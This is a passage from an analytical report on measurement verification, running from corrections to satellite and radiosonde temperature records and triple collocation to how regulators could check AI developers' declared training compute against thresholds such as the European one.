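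| Record and period | Fault | Trend before, °C per decade | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, global, 1979–1995 | Falling orbits | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| UAH satellite record, global, 1979 to about 2004 | Wrong correction for time of day | +0.087 | +0.125 |
| UAH satellite record, tropics, same period | Wrong correction for time of day | −0.015 | +0.051 |
| Balloons, tropical troposphere, 1979–1997 | Changing solar heating | −0.02 | +0.14 |

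The corrections brought the records closer together, but they still differed. Mears and Wentz's global trend was 0.193 °C per decade, well above UAH's corrected figure, although they put the uncertainty at 0.09. A summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, listed trends from four groups, ranging from 0.12 to 0.24. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, accepted that the change between day and night readings in the balloon data was probably spurious but concluded that significant problems remained. In *Robust Tropospheric Warming Revealed by Iteratively Homogenized Radiosonde Data*, Sherwood, Meyer and colleagues (2008) reprocessed the balloon records of 527 stations without using satellite data, so the balloon records could still serve as an independent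 check.

The UAH record now shows clear warming. Spencer (2026) puts the trend from January 1979 to May 2026 at 0.16 °C per decade globally, 0.22 over land and 0.13 over the oceans. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gave the same global figure in February. But differences between research groups have persisted. In 2018 UAH still had the smallest trend of the four main satellite records for the middle of the tropical troposphere. UAH was the only one of the four groups that did not keep all the data from the NOAA-14 satellite.

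Before 2005, the balloon records and the UAH satellite record both contained a false cooling, each from a different cause, and their agreement looked like good evidence for both. Scientists found the faults partly because they had a reason to look: the records contradicted the surface data and the models. A fault that pushed the records towards the expected answer might have lasted longer.

### A reference network

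Few of the weather services that launched the balloons had kept the information later scientists needed to correct the readings. The reference network GRUAN was a response to this problem. *Reference Quality Upper-Air Measurements* (Immler, Dykema and colleagues, 2010) sets out what a measurement needs before it can serve as a reference for other instruments.

The calibration must be *traceable*, meaning that an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons links it to a recognised standard. For temperature, the chain starts from the definition of the kelvin (a difference of 1 K is the same as 1 °C). A national metrology institute, which maintains a country's measurement standards, puts that definition into practice and calibrates a thermometer against it. The station keeps this thermometer as its working standard, and technicians compare each radiosonde with it before launch. Each step adds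 some uncertainty.

The processing must also be public so that anyone can repeat it. A case from Lindenberg, the German observatory that leads the network, shows why. Before launch, technicians placed each Vaisala RS92, then a widely used radiosonde, in the manufacturer's checking device, which compared it with two reference thermometers and adjusted it. The adjustment was typically about −0.3 K, larger than the factory calibration's stated uncertainty. The observatory could not find out why, because the device did not display its reference thermometers' readings. Immler and colleagues therefore assumed an uncertainty of 0.2 K, though they suspected it was lower. When the observatory added its own certified thermometer in 2009, the first results agreed to better than 0.1 K.

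Vaisala later published its correction for sunlight. *Reference Upper-Air Observations for Climate*, by Bodeker, Bojinski and colleagues, reports that GRUAN averaged it with a correction from the network's own laboratory tests, because nobody could tell which was more accurate. GRUAN's correction was about 0.05 K smaller than Vaisala's below 25 km and slightly larger above. Stations send their raw data to a central facility, which processes it all the same way and can reprocess it if someone discovers a new error.

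Finally, every reading must come with its own uncertainty, because the effect of sunlight on the sensor changes with height, cloud and the angle of the Sun. The network also has to separate random from systematic uncertainty. If 100 readings each have a random uncertainty of 0.2 K, their average has an uncertainty of 0.02 K, but if the 0.2 K comes from a calibration error that all 100 share, the average still has an uncertainty of 0.2 K. Over a decade, an undetected change in such an error could be larger than the warming that scientists are trying to measure.

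GRUAN's standards remain hard to meet. Its target uncertainty for temperature in the troposphere was 0.1 K, while perhaps the most accurate radiosonde available in 2010 had a claimed uncertainty of 0.3 K. Participants at a 2012 workshop discussed how to expand the network to 35 or 40 sites, several times the number of certified stations it had by late 2024.

### When two readings agree

Once two readings have stated uncertainties, there is a simple way to decide whether they agree. Immler and colleagues compare the difference between readings m₁ and m₂ with their combined uncertainty:

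|m₁ − m₂| < k × √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the two readings, and k sets how strict the test is. If the inequality holds with k = 1, the readings are "consistent". If it holds only with k = 2, they are "in agreement". If the difference exceeds the k = 2 limit, the readings are "significantly different", which would happen by chance in about 4.5% of cases. If it exceeds the k = 3 limit, they are "inconsistent", which would happen by chance in about 0.27% of cases.

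Suppose a balloon reading has an uncertainty of 0.3 K and a satellite reading 0.5 K. The combined uncertainty is √(0.09 + 0.25), or 0.58 K. But the balloon and the satellite never sample exactly the same air at the same moment. Immler and colleagues recognise this problem, although their formula has no term for it. An analyst can add the collocation mismatch, the difference to be expected from the gap in place and time, as a third term. With a mismatch of 0.6 K, the limit at k = 1 becomes

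√(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.84 K

The extra term can change whether two readings agree. Without it, a difference of 1.2 K just exceeds the k = 2 limit of 1.17 K, so the readings are significantly different. With it, the limit rises to 1.67 K and they agree. An analyst who overestimates the mismatch therefore makes the test too easy to pass and may miss a real fault in one of the instruments.

The test can also show whether the stated uncertainties are realistic. In a large set of comparisons, about 32% of pairs should fall outside the k = 1 limit and about 4.5% outside the k = 2 limit. If far fewer than 32% fall outside k = 1, the uncertainties are probably too large. If far more than 4.5% fall outside k = 2, the uncertainties are too small or a systematic error was missed. If only one reading has a stated uncertainty, the analyst can set the other's uncertainty to zero, but if neither has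 one, no meaningful test is possible.

Flying several radiosondes on the same balloon removes most of the mismatch. Manufacturers brought their instruments to Lindenberg for such a comparison in 2008. On a flight that November, the temperatures measured in the troposphere mostly agreed within the RS92's estimated uncertainty. They differed by more than that between 1 and 2 km, just after the balloon had passed through a cloud, because water evaporating from the sensors cooled them by different amounts. In the stratosphere, some instruments differed significantly from the RS92, most probably because sunlight heated them more.

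None of the instruments on that balloon was a trusted reference, so they could all have been wrong in the same direction. Triple collocation, which estimates the errors of three instruments from the differences between their measurements, would not have revealed a bias shared by all three. Comparing instruments with each other can identify one that disagrees with the rest, but showing that the whole group is right requires a link to an outside standard.

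### Two ways to count operations

Finding an outside standard is in one respect easier for training compute than for temperature, because operations are discrete events and counting them does not depend on a sensor that drifts or overheats. But Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute across different types of model and training. As a result, two honest people can count different operations and both call the result training compute.

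The hardware-based calculation starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

The parameter-based calculation starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter, per token, in training a standard language model. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as those relating each token to the others in a long text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

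Llama 3 405B, an openly released model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, so each training token requires about 2.4 × 10^12 operations. Erben and colleagues put its main training phase at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens. By the hardware formula, 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 69 days to perform that many operations.

The two formulas can describe different quantities. The parameter formula gives the number of operations that the model's mathematics requires, but a chip may execute more, commonly because memory is limited. While making a prediction, the program produces intermediate results that it will need again when it adjusts the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the program discard some and recalculate them later. If it recalculates all of them, it repeats the whole prediction step and executes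 about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six.

A run that requires 9 × 10^24 operations would then execute 1.2 × 10^25. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two, so whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk could depend on which count the regulator means. The same ambiguity affects utilisation, because some engineers count only the required operations and others count everything the chip executes. In this example, a run with 40% utilisation by the first definition has 53% by the second, so a declaration that states utilisation without defining it leaves the total uncertain by a third.

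Erben and colleagues compared the two calculations for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that regulators compare the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) with the threshold. This treats the two methods equally and reduces the effect of an honest mistake in either.

It protects less against a dishonest developer. Suppose both calculations correctly give 1.2 × 10^25, but the developer reports one of them as 8 × 10^24. The geometric mean is then 9.8 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. The two reported figures differ by a factor of 1.5, close to the average for honest estimates, so the gap would not look suspicious. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten. That is reasonable for a run of 10^26 operations,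 but a developer close to the threshold gains the most from a small error.

### What goes into the count

The *number format* matters when an observer estimates compute from the chips and the running time, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An observer who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit numbers could underestimate a run by up to half. The format doesn't affect the parameter formula, since a multiplication counts as one operation either way. Unlike the European threshold, California's includes integer operations, so a developer who did part of the training with integers might arrive at different totals in the two places.

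*Failed runs* use chips and electricity without contributing to the final model. When a machine breaks down, the developer normally returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. Sometimes a developer abandons a run altogether. If it does so halfway through and starts again from the beginning, the chips execute about 1.5 times as many operations as the final model needed.

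Erben and colleagues propose a rule that would settle such cases. Under this rule, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The abandoned half of the run did neither, so it would not count, but a power meter would still record it. To compare the meter's readings with the declaration, an observer would need to know which runs had failed, and a dishonest operator could describe useful training as a failure.

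*Synthetic data* is training material that an AI model has produced. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold, to write 10 trillion tokens. Under the rule that Erben and colleagues propose, this computation does not count if the data could be reused to train other models. They would count a teacher model's work if the new model learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of from finished text, although the teacher may perform much the same arithmetic in both cases. They recognise that any definition gives developers a reason to choose methods that keep the official count low. The AI Act's explanatory text is broader than their rule because it refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, which could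 include generating reusable data.

The hardest cases arise when a model helps produce its own training data. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts (called rollouts), and training makes the successful ones more likely. Erben and colleagues examine AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The proposed rule also counts the operations used to generate the moves, because the moves depended on what the system had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training another system.

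Erben and colleagues reach a different result for Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers had Tülu and a group of other models answer a set of prompts. Another model graded the answers, and the developers used pairs of better and worse ones for training. Erben and colleagues class the graded answers as reusable data and would not count the compute used to write them, even when Tülu wrote them itself. Their test is whether the data would keep their value for another model. This principle is reasonable, but an observer outside the building could not apply it, because the chips do the same kind of work whether or not the answers are reusable.

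Rollouts can also cause the parameter formula to undercount operations. Suppose a model generates eight answers to each question, all of the same length, and the developer trains it only on the best one. For each parameter and each token of the chosen answer, generating all eight answers takes 8 × 2 = 16 operations and training takes 6. A developer who puts only the chosen answers into the formula records 6 of the 22 operations, or 27%. The hardware formula gives an overestimate if an observer applies the training utilisation to the whole period, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train on it.

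These later stages used to be small enough to ignore. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of them, fine-tuning Llama 3 on example answers, added about 1% to the compute used in its main training phase. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that about 20% of the compute was spent after the main phase. They would let developers leave out the details of minor techniques that together account for less than 20% of the total, so DeepSeek-R1's later stages are already at that limit.

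The consistency test can be adapted to such figures by applying it to their logarithms, because errors in compute estimates are better expressed as factors than as fixed amounts. Suppose an observer's estimate happens to equal the true figure for the company that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 3 × 10^25. If the declaration has a standard uncertainty of a factor of 1.2 and the observer's estimate a factor of 1.4, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.47. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the figures is slightly more than three times the combined uncertainty, so they are inconsistent. If the observer's uncertainty is instead a factor of 2, the gap is only 1.7 times the combined uncertainty, and the false declaration passes as "in agreement".

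A difference in definitions affects this test much as collocation mismatch does. If the company counts required operations and the observer counts executed ones, their totals may differ by a third even when both are right. The observer could add a term to allow for this, but that would weaken the test. Some mismatch is unavoidable in atmospheric measurements because two instruments seldom sample the same air, but a regulator could remove much of the mismatch in compute totals by specifying which operations to count.

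### An observatory for known workloads

Even with a definition, observers would still lack measurements from runs whose compute they already know. A 2026 proposal for an Open Compute Verification Observatory aims to provide them. Publicly funded computing centres would publish telemetry from their AI chips, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfer, labelled with what the chips were doing at the time. Nvidia's chips already provide these readings, so collecting them would cost the centres little. Researchers could use the archive to develop and compare methods for distinguishing training from answering users' questions and from work unrelated to AI.

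The proposal suggests starting in Switzerland. Alps, a public supercomputer there with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, was used to train Apertus, a model whose developers released its parameters and training data. Leading AI companies run larger systems but would probably not publish labels, while individual researchers can label their runs but have too few chips. A public project can provide both the labels and enough chips. Alps could reach the European threshold in about a month, so measurements there could come from runs of a relevant size.

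The author's model is Galmon, a network that volunteers built after Europe's Galileo navigation satellites failed for about a week in July 2019. Within roughly two months, the volunteers were using receivers to track the satellites' clocks and orbits and were publishing any anomalies. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signal to everyone and the European Union had published the signal's format.

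The author concedes that AI chips are different. Their telemetry stays inside the data centre unless the operator releases it, and the operator can forge it because the operator's own software reports it. A voluntary scheme would also attract the organisations that nobody is worried about. It might even do harm if a company could join, appear cooperative and then argue that stricter checks were unnecessary. The author accepts that the observatory could not verify a treaty and presents it as a first shared body of measurements that others could build on.

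These objections are serious if the observatory is supposed to monitor AI companies, but less so if its purpose is calibration. GRUAN's stations are valuable because scientists can use their careful measurements to check other instruments, even though the stations do not cover the globe. Labelled runs on a public cluster could do something similar for power meters. If researchers know the model's size, the number of tokens and the electricity used, they can work out how many operations a given amount of energy represents and how much that varies from run to run.

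For this purpose the labels would have to include the operation count by both formulas, the number format, the amount of recalculation, and the time lost to failures, as well as "training" or "not training". The power readings would also need a link to an outside standard, such as a certified meter on the supply to some of the machines. Without one, the observatory would depend on the chip maker's own sensors and software, much as Lindenberg once depended on Vaisala's checking device. A calibration from Nvidia chips in Switzerland would not automatically apply to Google's or Amazon's chips, so the observatory would need labelled runs on those as well.

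## Independent errors: checking instruments against each other when the truth is unknown

Calibration compares an instrument with a trusted standard, but most measurements are made far from any standard. A meteorologist may have wind speeds for the middle of the Pacific from a buoy, a satellite and a weather model without knowing which is closest to the truth. The differences between the three are enough to work out how accurate each one is, provided their errors are unrelated. If two of them share an error, the same calculation gives wrong answers, often with no sign of a problem.

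### Triple collocation

Comparing two instruments is not enough to determine how much error each one has. Suppose a buoy and a satellite measure the same winds many times, and the variance of the difference between their readings (a measure of its spread) is 1.25 m²/s². Either instrument could be responsible for most of that variance. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012) notes that researchers often treat one instrument as a perfect reference and attribute the whole difference to the other.

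A third instrument makes that assumption unnecessary. Ad Stoffelen, of the Dutch weather service KNMI, introduced triple collocation in 1998 to assess winds from a scatterometer, a satellite radar that infers the wind from the roughness of the sea. The other two sources were buoys and a weather model. In the simplest case all three are already calibrated, so each reading is the true wind t plus a random error:

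buoy: x₁ = t + e₁

satellite: x₂ = t + e₂

model: x₃ = t + e₃

Subtracting one reading from another removes t, which nobody knows, and leaves only errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of each difference, D, is the sum of the two instruments' error variances, σ²:

D₁₂ = σ₁² + σ₂²

D₁₃ = σ₁² + σ₃²

D₂₃ = σ₂² + σ₃²

The sum of D₁₂ and D₁₃ contains the buoy's variance twice and the other two variances once each. Subtracting D₂₃ leaves twice the buoy's variance, so

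σ₁² = ½ (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)

The formulas for the satellite and the model follow the same pattern.

Suppose the true error variances are 0.25 for the buoy, 1.00 for the satellite and 0.64 for the model. The meteorologist knows neither these values nor the true wind speeds, but can calculate D₁₂ = 1.25, D₁₃ = 0.89 and D₂₃ = 1.64 from the readings. The buoy's error variance is then ½ (1.25 + 0.89 − 1.64) = 0.25, and the other two formulas give 1.00 for the satellite and 0.64 for the model.

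When the instruments are uncalibrated, the method can also estimate how much to scale and shift the readings from two of them to match the third. But any constant error in the third instrument then carries over to the other two. According to Vogelzang and Stoffelen, the method also requires that a linear correction be adequate over the whole range of wind speeds, that the size of the errors not depend on the wind, and that the errors be independent of the true wind and of each other.

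### When two instruments share an error

Suppose that scientists developed the satellite's retrieval by fitting it to the model's winds, so that the two now tend to be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians describe this tendency with a *covariance*, c, which is zero for independent errors. The variance of the difference becomes

D₂₃ = σ₂² + σ₃² − 2c₂₃

With a covariance of 0.3, D₂₃ falls from 1.64 to 1.04, while D₁₂ and D₁₃ stay the same. Putting the new value into the formulas gives the last column of the table.

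| Source | True error variance | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if satellite and model share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Satellite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Model | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The buoy's estimated error variance has more than doubled, although the buoy itself has not changed. The satellite and the model both look more accurate than they are, and the model now looks the most accurate of the three. In general, a covariance between two instruments' errors is added to the third instrument's estimate and subtracted from their own. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012) give a starker example in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*. With true error variances of 1, 3 and 3 and a covariance of 1 between the errors of the two poorer instruments, all three estimates come out as 2,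 so the best instrument looks no better than the others.

A very large covariance can be detected if it produces a negative variance, which is impossible. But in the buoy example, this happens only when the correlation between the satellite's and the model's errors exceeds 0.8. The covariance of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 and produces plausible results.

Adding more instruments does not solve the problem. Zwieback and colleagues count M(M + 1)/2 unknown error variances and covariances for M instruments, but only M(M − 1)/2 independent measurements, one for each pair of instruments, so the analyst is always M equations short. With three instruments, the analyst fills the gap by assuming that all three covariances are zero. With four, the analyst can estimate a covariance from the data, but only by assuming that others are zero. In the extreme case, five instruments that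 share the same error agree with each other as exactly as five perfect ones, so comparing their readings cannot distinguish the two situations.

Errors can also be correlated when every instrument is working correctly. A buoy and a satellite may both pick up a small patch of strong wind that is missing from a coarser model. This real detail counts as an error shared by the buoy and satellite if the aim is to measure the average wind over the model's grid cell, but its absence counts as an error in the model if the aim is to measure the wind at the satellite's finer scale. Vogelzang and Stoffelen handle this by estimating the variance of the missing detail separately. An accuracy figure from triple collocation is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states what scale it refers to.

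### Errors shared by real instruments

Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, looked for shared errors in about 2 million matched measurements of ocean wind from late 2018 to the end of 2024. Three of their sources were satellite instruments that work in different ways. ASCAT is a scatterometer, GMI records natural microwave emission, and the CYGNSS satellites pick up navigation signals reflected from the sea. The fourth was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

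Balasubramaniam and Ruf took each satellite's difference from ERA5 as its error and found that the errors were correlated for every pair of satellites, despite their different physics. The correlation between ASCAT and GMI was notably strong. Part of this result comes from the method, because ERA5's error enters both differences in a pair and makes them rise and fall together. The correlations changed when they used ASCAT as the reference instead. But there are also good reasons to expect the satellites to share errors. ERA5 takes in winds from ASCAT and GMI, and one of the CYGNSS products relies on a formula that its developers derived with ERA5. The satellites' retrievals may also have been trained on the same reference winds. The study did not try to separate these causes.

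They then built a simulator in which they knew the true errors. Changing the distribution of wind speeds, or adding moderate bias or noise to the reference, usually altered the estimated variances by only a few per cent. Correlated errors, or a reference with the wrong scale, caused large biases or made the calculation unstable. The simulator can supply a correction for correlated errors if the user knows roughly how strong the correlation is. The user can't get that from the three sets of readings and has to infer it from how the instruments were built and calibrated.

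### Models that have absorbed the observations

ERA5's link with ASCAT and GMI is a result of data assimilation. For a single temperature, the correction has a simple form:

corrected value = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

The weight w is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the error variances of the forecast and the observation. If the error variance is 1.00 K² for the forecast and 0.25 K² for a balloon reading, w is 0.8, and the corrected value is much closer to the balloon reading than to the forecast.

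Suppose the true temperature is −18 °C and the forecast is exactly right, but sunlight has warmed the balloon's sensor so that it reads −17 °C. Correcting the forecast with this reading gives −17.2 °C. Checking the balloon against the corrected model would then show a difference of only 0.2 K, although the balloon was wrong by 1 K. The same happens on average over many readings. If the balloon and the corrected model had independent errors, the variance of their difference would be 0.45 K², but it is 0.05 K² because most of the balloon's error is now also in the model.

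Real systems weigh millions of observations together, so a single balloon usually has less influence than this. But neighbouring balloons often carry the same type of sensor and launch in the same sunlight, so their errors push the model in the same direction.

A better check, which forecasters do routinely, is to compare the balloon's reading with the forecast from before the correction, which does not yet include that reading. But the forecast started from an earlier state that the previous day's balloons had helped to set. To remove the balloons' influence entirely, scientists have to run the model again without any of them. This makes the check more independent but the model less accurate, since it has fewer observations.

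Aeolus, a European Space Agency satellite that operated from 2018 to 2023, shows how hard it can be to avoid this circularity. It carried the first lidar to measure wind from space, using the Doppler shift of light scattered back by the air. As it orbited, small temperature differences across its telescope's main mirror changed the light's path and caused wind errors of up to several metres per second. Thermometers on the mirror recorded these differences, but engineers still needed to know what wind error each pattern caused. From 2020, ECMWF estimated this by comparing Aeolus winds with its own model's winds and fitting the wind differences to the mirror temperatures. It also assimilated the corrected winds into the same model.

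After this correction, the average winds from Aeolus and the ECMWF model were bound to agree closely, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right. Aeolus still kept much of its independence from the model. The correction depended only on a few mirror temperatures, so it could transfer only those model errors that happened to vary with them. Such errors are conceivable, because the mirror's temperature varied with the sunlight and heat coming from the Earth below, and a model's wind errors may also vary between regions. The correction would not have transferred an error in the model's wind at one height over one storm.

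Aeolus also had a reference that did not depend on a weather model. The ground does not move, so a laser echo from it should show a speed of zero, and any other value is an error. Scientists showed that they could fit the mirror correction to ground echoes instead of to a weather model.

An observer of AI compute could create the same kind of loop. Suppose a company has always declared 30% of the operations it performed, and the observer uses those declarations to work out how many operations it performs per kilowatt-hour. The observer's figure will be 30% of the true one. If the company then declares 30% of the operations in its next run, the declaration will match the observer's estimate even if the electricity meter is accurate. To avoid this, the observer needs a figure from runs measured by someone other than the company.

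### Apertus 70B by parameters, hardware and energy

Apertus, the open model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, is a good test of how independent different compute estimates are, because its developers published unusually full records. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that they trained the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

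6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers calculated 6.74 × 10^24 with a short program that also counts the smaller operations the formula leaves out. The 7% difference is normal. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed count was about 6% higher than the simple formula's result.

For the hardware estimate, the main run took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU, or AI chip, working for one hour). The chip's peak is close to the H100's 10^15 operations per second. At the 40% utilisation used in earlier examples, the total is

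6 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 28% above the developers' count. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation, which would put the run between 4.3 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. An observer who knew the correct number of GPU-hours, but had only this range for utilisation, could not tell whether the run had crossed the European threshold of 10^25.

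The compute estimate also depends on which hours are counted. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that the 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime and early performance problems. They estimate that, with a settled system, the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, which at 40% utilisation implies 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure is too high because the chips are not training for all of the 90 days.

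The developers calculated the published energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) rather than reading it from a meter. They assumed that each chip module drew 560 watts and multiplied this by 4,096 modules and 90 days. To convert the energy back into operations, an observer would divide by the same 560 watts, which cancels the assumption and recovers the same GPU-hours, and then multiply by the same peak rate and utilisation. The energy figure is therefore not a third source of evidence.

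| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) | What the developers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Model size and token count |
| Parameters, detailed | Program counting each type of operation | 6.74 × 10^24 | Model design and token count |
| Hardware, recorded use | 6 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 8.6 × 10^24 | GPU-hours |
| Hardware, calendar time | 4,096 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^25 | Number of chips and expected duration |
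| Energy | 5 GWh at 560 watts per chip, 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^25 | Number of chips, expected duration and assumed power |

The highest and lowest results differ by about a factor of two, which is as much as Erben and colleagues expect from honest estimates. They also lie on opposite sides of the European threshold. The last two rows agree exactly only because they are the same calculation.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), from the computing centre that hosts Alps, reports similar figures: more than 6 million GPU-hours and roughly three months of training. This is not independent confirmation, because several of the centre's staff helped write the developers' report, and leading Apertus developers co-wrote the centre's paper, which reproduces performance graphs from the earlier report. Both documents give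 the same speed, 723 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, which fits the reported total well, but the speed and the total come from the same set of records.

Outsiders can check some of these records. Anyone can download Apertus and count its parameters. The developers also released their training code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so someone with enough chips could repeat a short stretch of it. Outsiders would have neither the parameters nor the intermediate copies of a closed model.

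A real meter reading would add more, but it would need interpretation. Alps also runs weather and climate simulations, so a meter at the building's entrance would include work unrelated to Apertus. Staff can reassign machines between uses, so a meter on one section might miss part of the run. The amount of computation per kilowatt-hour can also change. Coles and colleagues describe a setting that shifts power from the chips' memory to their arithmetic units. It made training faster within the same power limit, so the meter reading might barely change while operations per second rose.

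### Utilisation that comes from the parameter formula

The hardware estimate becomes more precise if the developer reports the utilisation it achieved. But developers usually calculate that utilisation from the model's size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, multiplies six operations per active parameter per token by the training speed, then divides by the peak rate of an Nvidia B300 chip. The result was 21% when training ran steadily, and 18% when the average included the slow periods after restarts.

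Written out for a whole run, the calculation is

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens / (chips × time × peak rate)

Putting this into the hardware formula cancels the chips, the time and the peak rate, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two estimates must then agree, whatever numbers the developer puts in. If the developer understates the number of tokens, both estimates fall by the same amount.

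The false figure would still make the company's utilisation look low. Suppose the company that performs 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^24 hides the difference by understating its tokens, but reports its chips and hours correctly. If its true utilisation was 40%, the declared figures imply 12%. An inspector could reasonably ask why such an expensive cluster was running so slowly.

Low utilisation is weak evidence of fraud, though, because honest runs can have it too. The *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours and a training corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens for a French model with about 7 billion parameters. If the model was trained on that many tokens, the run required about 10^23 FLOP, and utilisation was only about 5%. An observer who assumed 40% would overestimate the run's compute almost ninefold. Lucie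 was a small research project, and a company spending far more on chips has a stronger reason to use them well. But Beam's 18% is also below the usual range.

An independent hardware estimate therefore needs a measure of utilisation that does not depend on the model's size. Coles and colleagues describe a possible source: the Swiss centre is developing tools that summarise the chips' activity readings as a score, instead of relying on tokens per second. These readings could expose a false token count, although the operator would still collect them.

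### The tenfold rule

Erben and colleagues recommend comparing as many estimates as possible, because each extra estimate makes it harder to keep a false declaration consistent. They suggest that the regulator make its own estimate from the energy used in training, alongside the provider's hardware and parameter calculations. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance, and the regulator could ask the provider to justify its inputs in more detail.

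A tenfold limit is reasonable for an observer who has to guess the utilisation, but too loose for a provider that has measured it. Honest estimates normally agree within a factor of two. But if an observer applied 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, to Lucie's chip-hours, the result would be about 13 times the parameter estimate, and an honest project would fail even the tenfold test.

The tenfold limit also leaves a lot of room to manipulate the geometric mean that Erben and colleagues would compare with the threshold. Suppose a provider's run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider reports one estimate correctly but gives 3.2 × 10^24 for the other. The estimates differ by a factor of 9.4, so they pass the tenfold test, and their geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the European threshold of 10^25. By falsifying one figure, the provider has hidden a run three times the size of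 the threshold. With a twofold limit, the largest run it could hide this way would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A regulator could treat a gap of more than twofold as a reason to ask about utilisation, failed runs and number formats, and a gap of more than tenfold as evidence against the provider unless it had a good explanation. Neither limit would catch consistent falsification, but records from the cloud company that rents out the chips would add a source outside the provider's control. Erben and colleagues also suggest using these records, but note that they are less valuable when the cloud company and the provider are closely integrated or are the same company.

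### Six estimates for one data centre

Outsiders' estimates can share sources too. Epoch AI's six power estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW after comparing them.

The highest estimate is only 37% above the lowest, which would be strong evidence if the six were independent. But Crusoe, the company developing the site, published both a power capacity and a number of chips in its 2024 impact report. An analyst can use the power capacity directly and calculate a second estimate from the chips. If Crusoe later changed its plans, both estimates would be out of date.

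The two modelling methods also use the same factor to convert IT power into whole-building power, which is 1.4 by default for a site like this. If the true factor were 1.2, both estimates would be 17% too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error. If Abilene was among the sites Epoch AI used to tune its cooling model, the cooling estimate is not entirely independent of the other evidence.

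The electrical equipment offers a more independent comparison. Satellite images of Abilene show substations and gas turbines, which indicate how much electricity the site can receive or generate, as well as cooling units, which indicate how much heat it can remove. Owners may build spare capacity into either, but misjudging a fan's size would not affect an estimate based on a turbine.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra estimates. If n estimates are equally uncertain and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

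n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. Six estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. If each has a standard uncertainty of a factor of 1.4, the average of six independent estimates would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.15. With the correlation, the factor is about 1.29. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. To estimate the real correlation, an analyst would need similar sets of estimates for many sites whose true power is known.

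### Many winds, but only one run

Triple collocation relies on averages over many cases, so comparing the parameter, hardware and energy estimates of a single training run would not be enough to determine the parameter estimate's error. The comparison would use the logarithms of the estimates because their errors are multiplicative. According to Vogelzang and Stoffelen, it typically takes a year to collect enough matched wind measurements. Zwieback and colleagues show that for three instruments of similar quality, the relative uncertainty of an estimated error variance is about √(5/N), where N is the number of independent cases. The uncertainty is therefore about 22% with 100 cases and 10% with 500.

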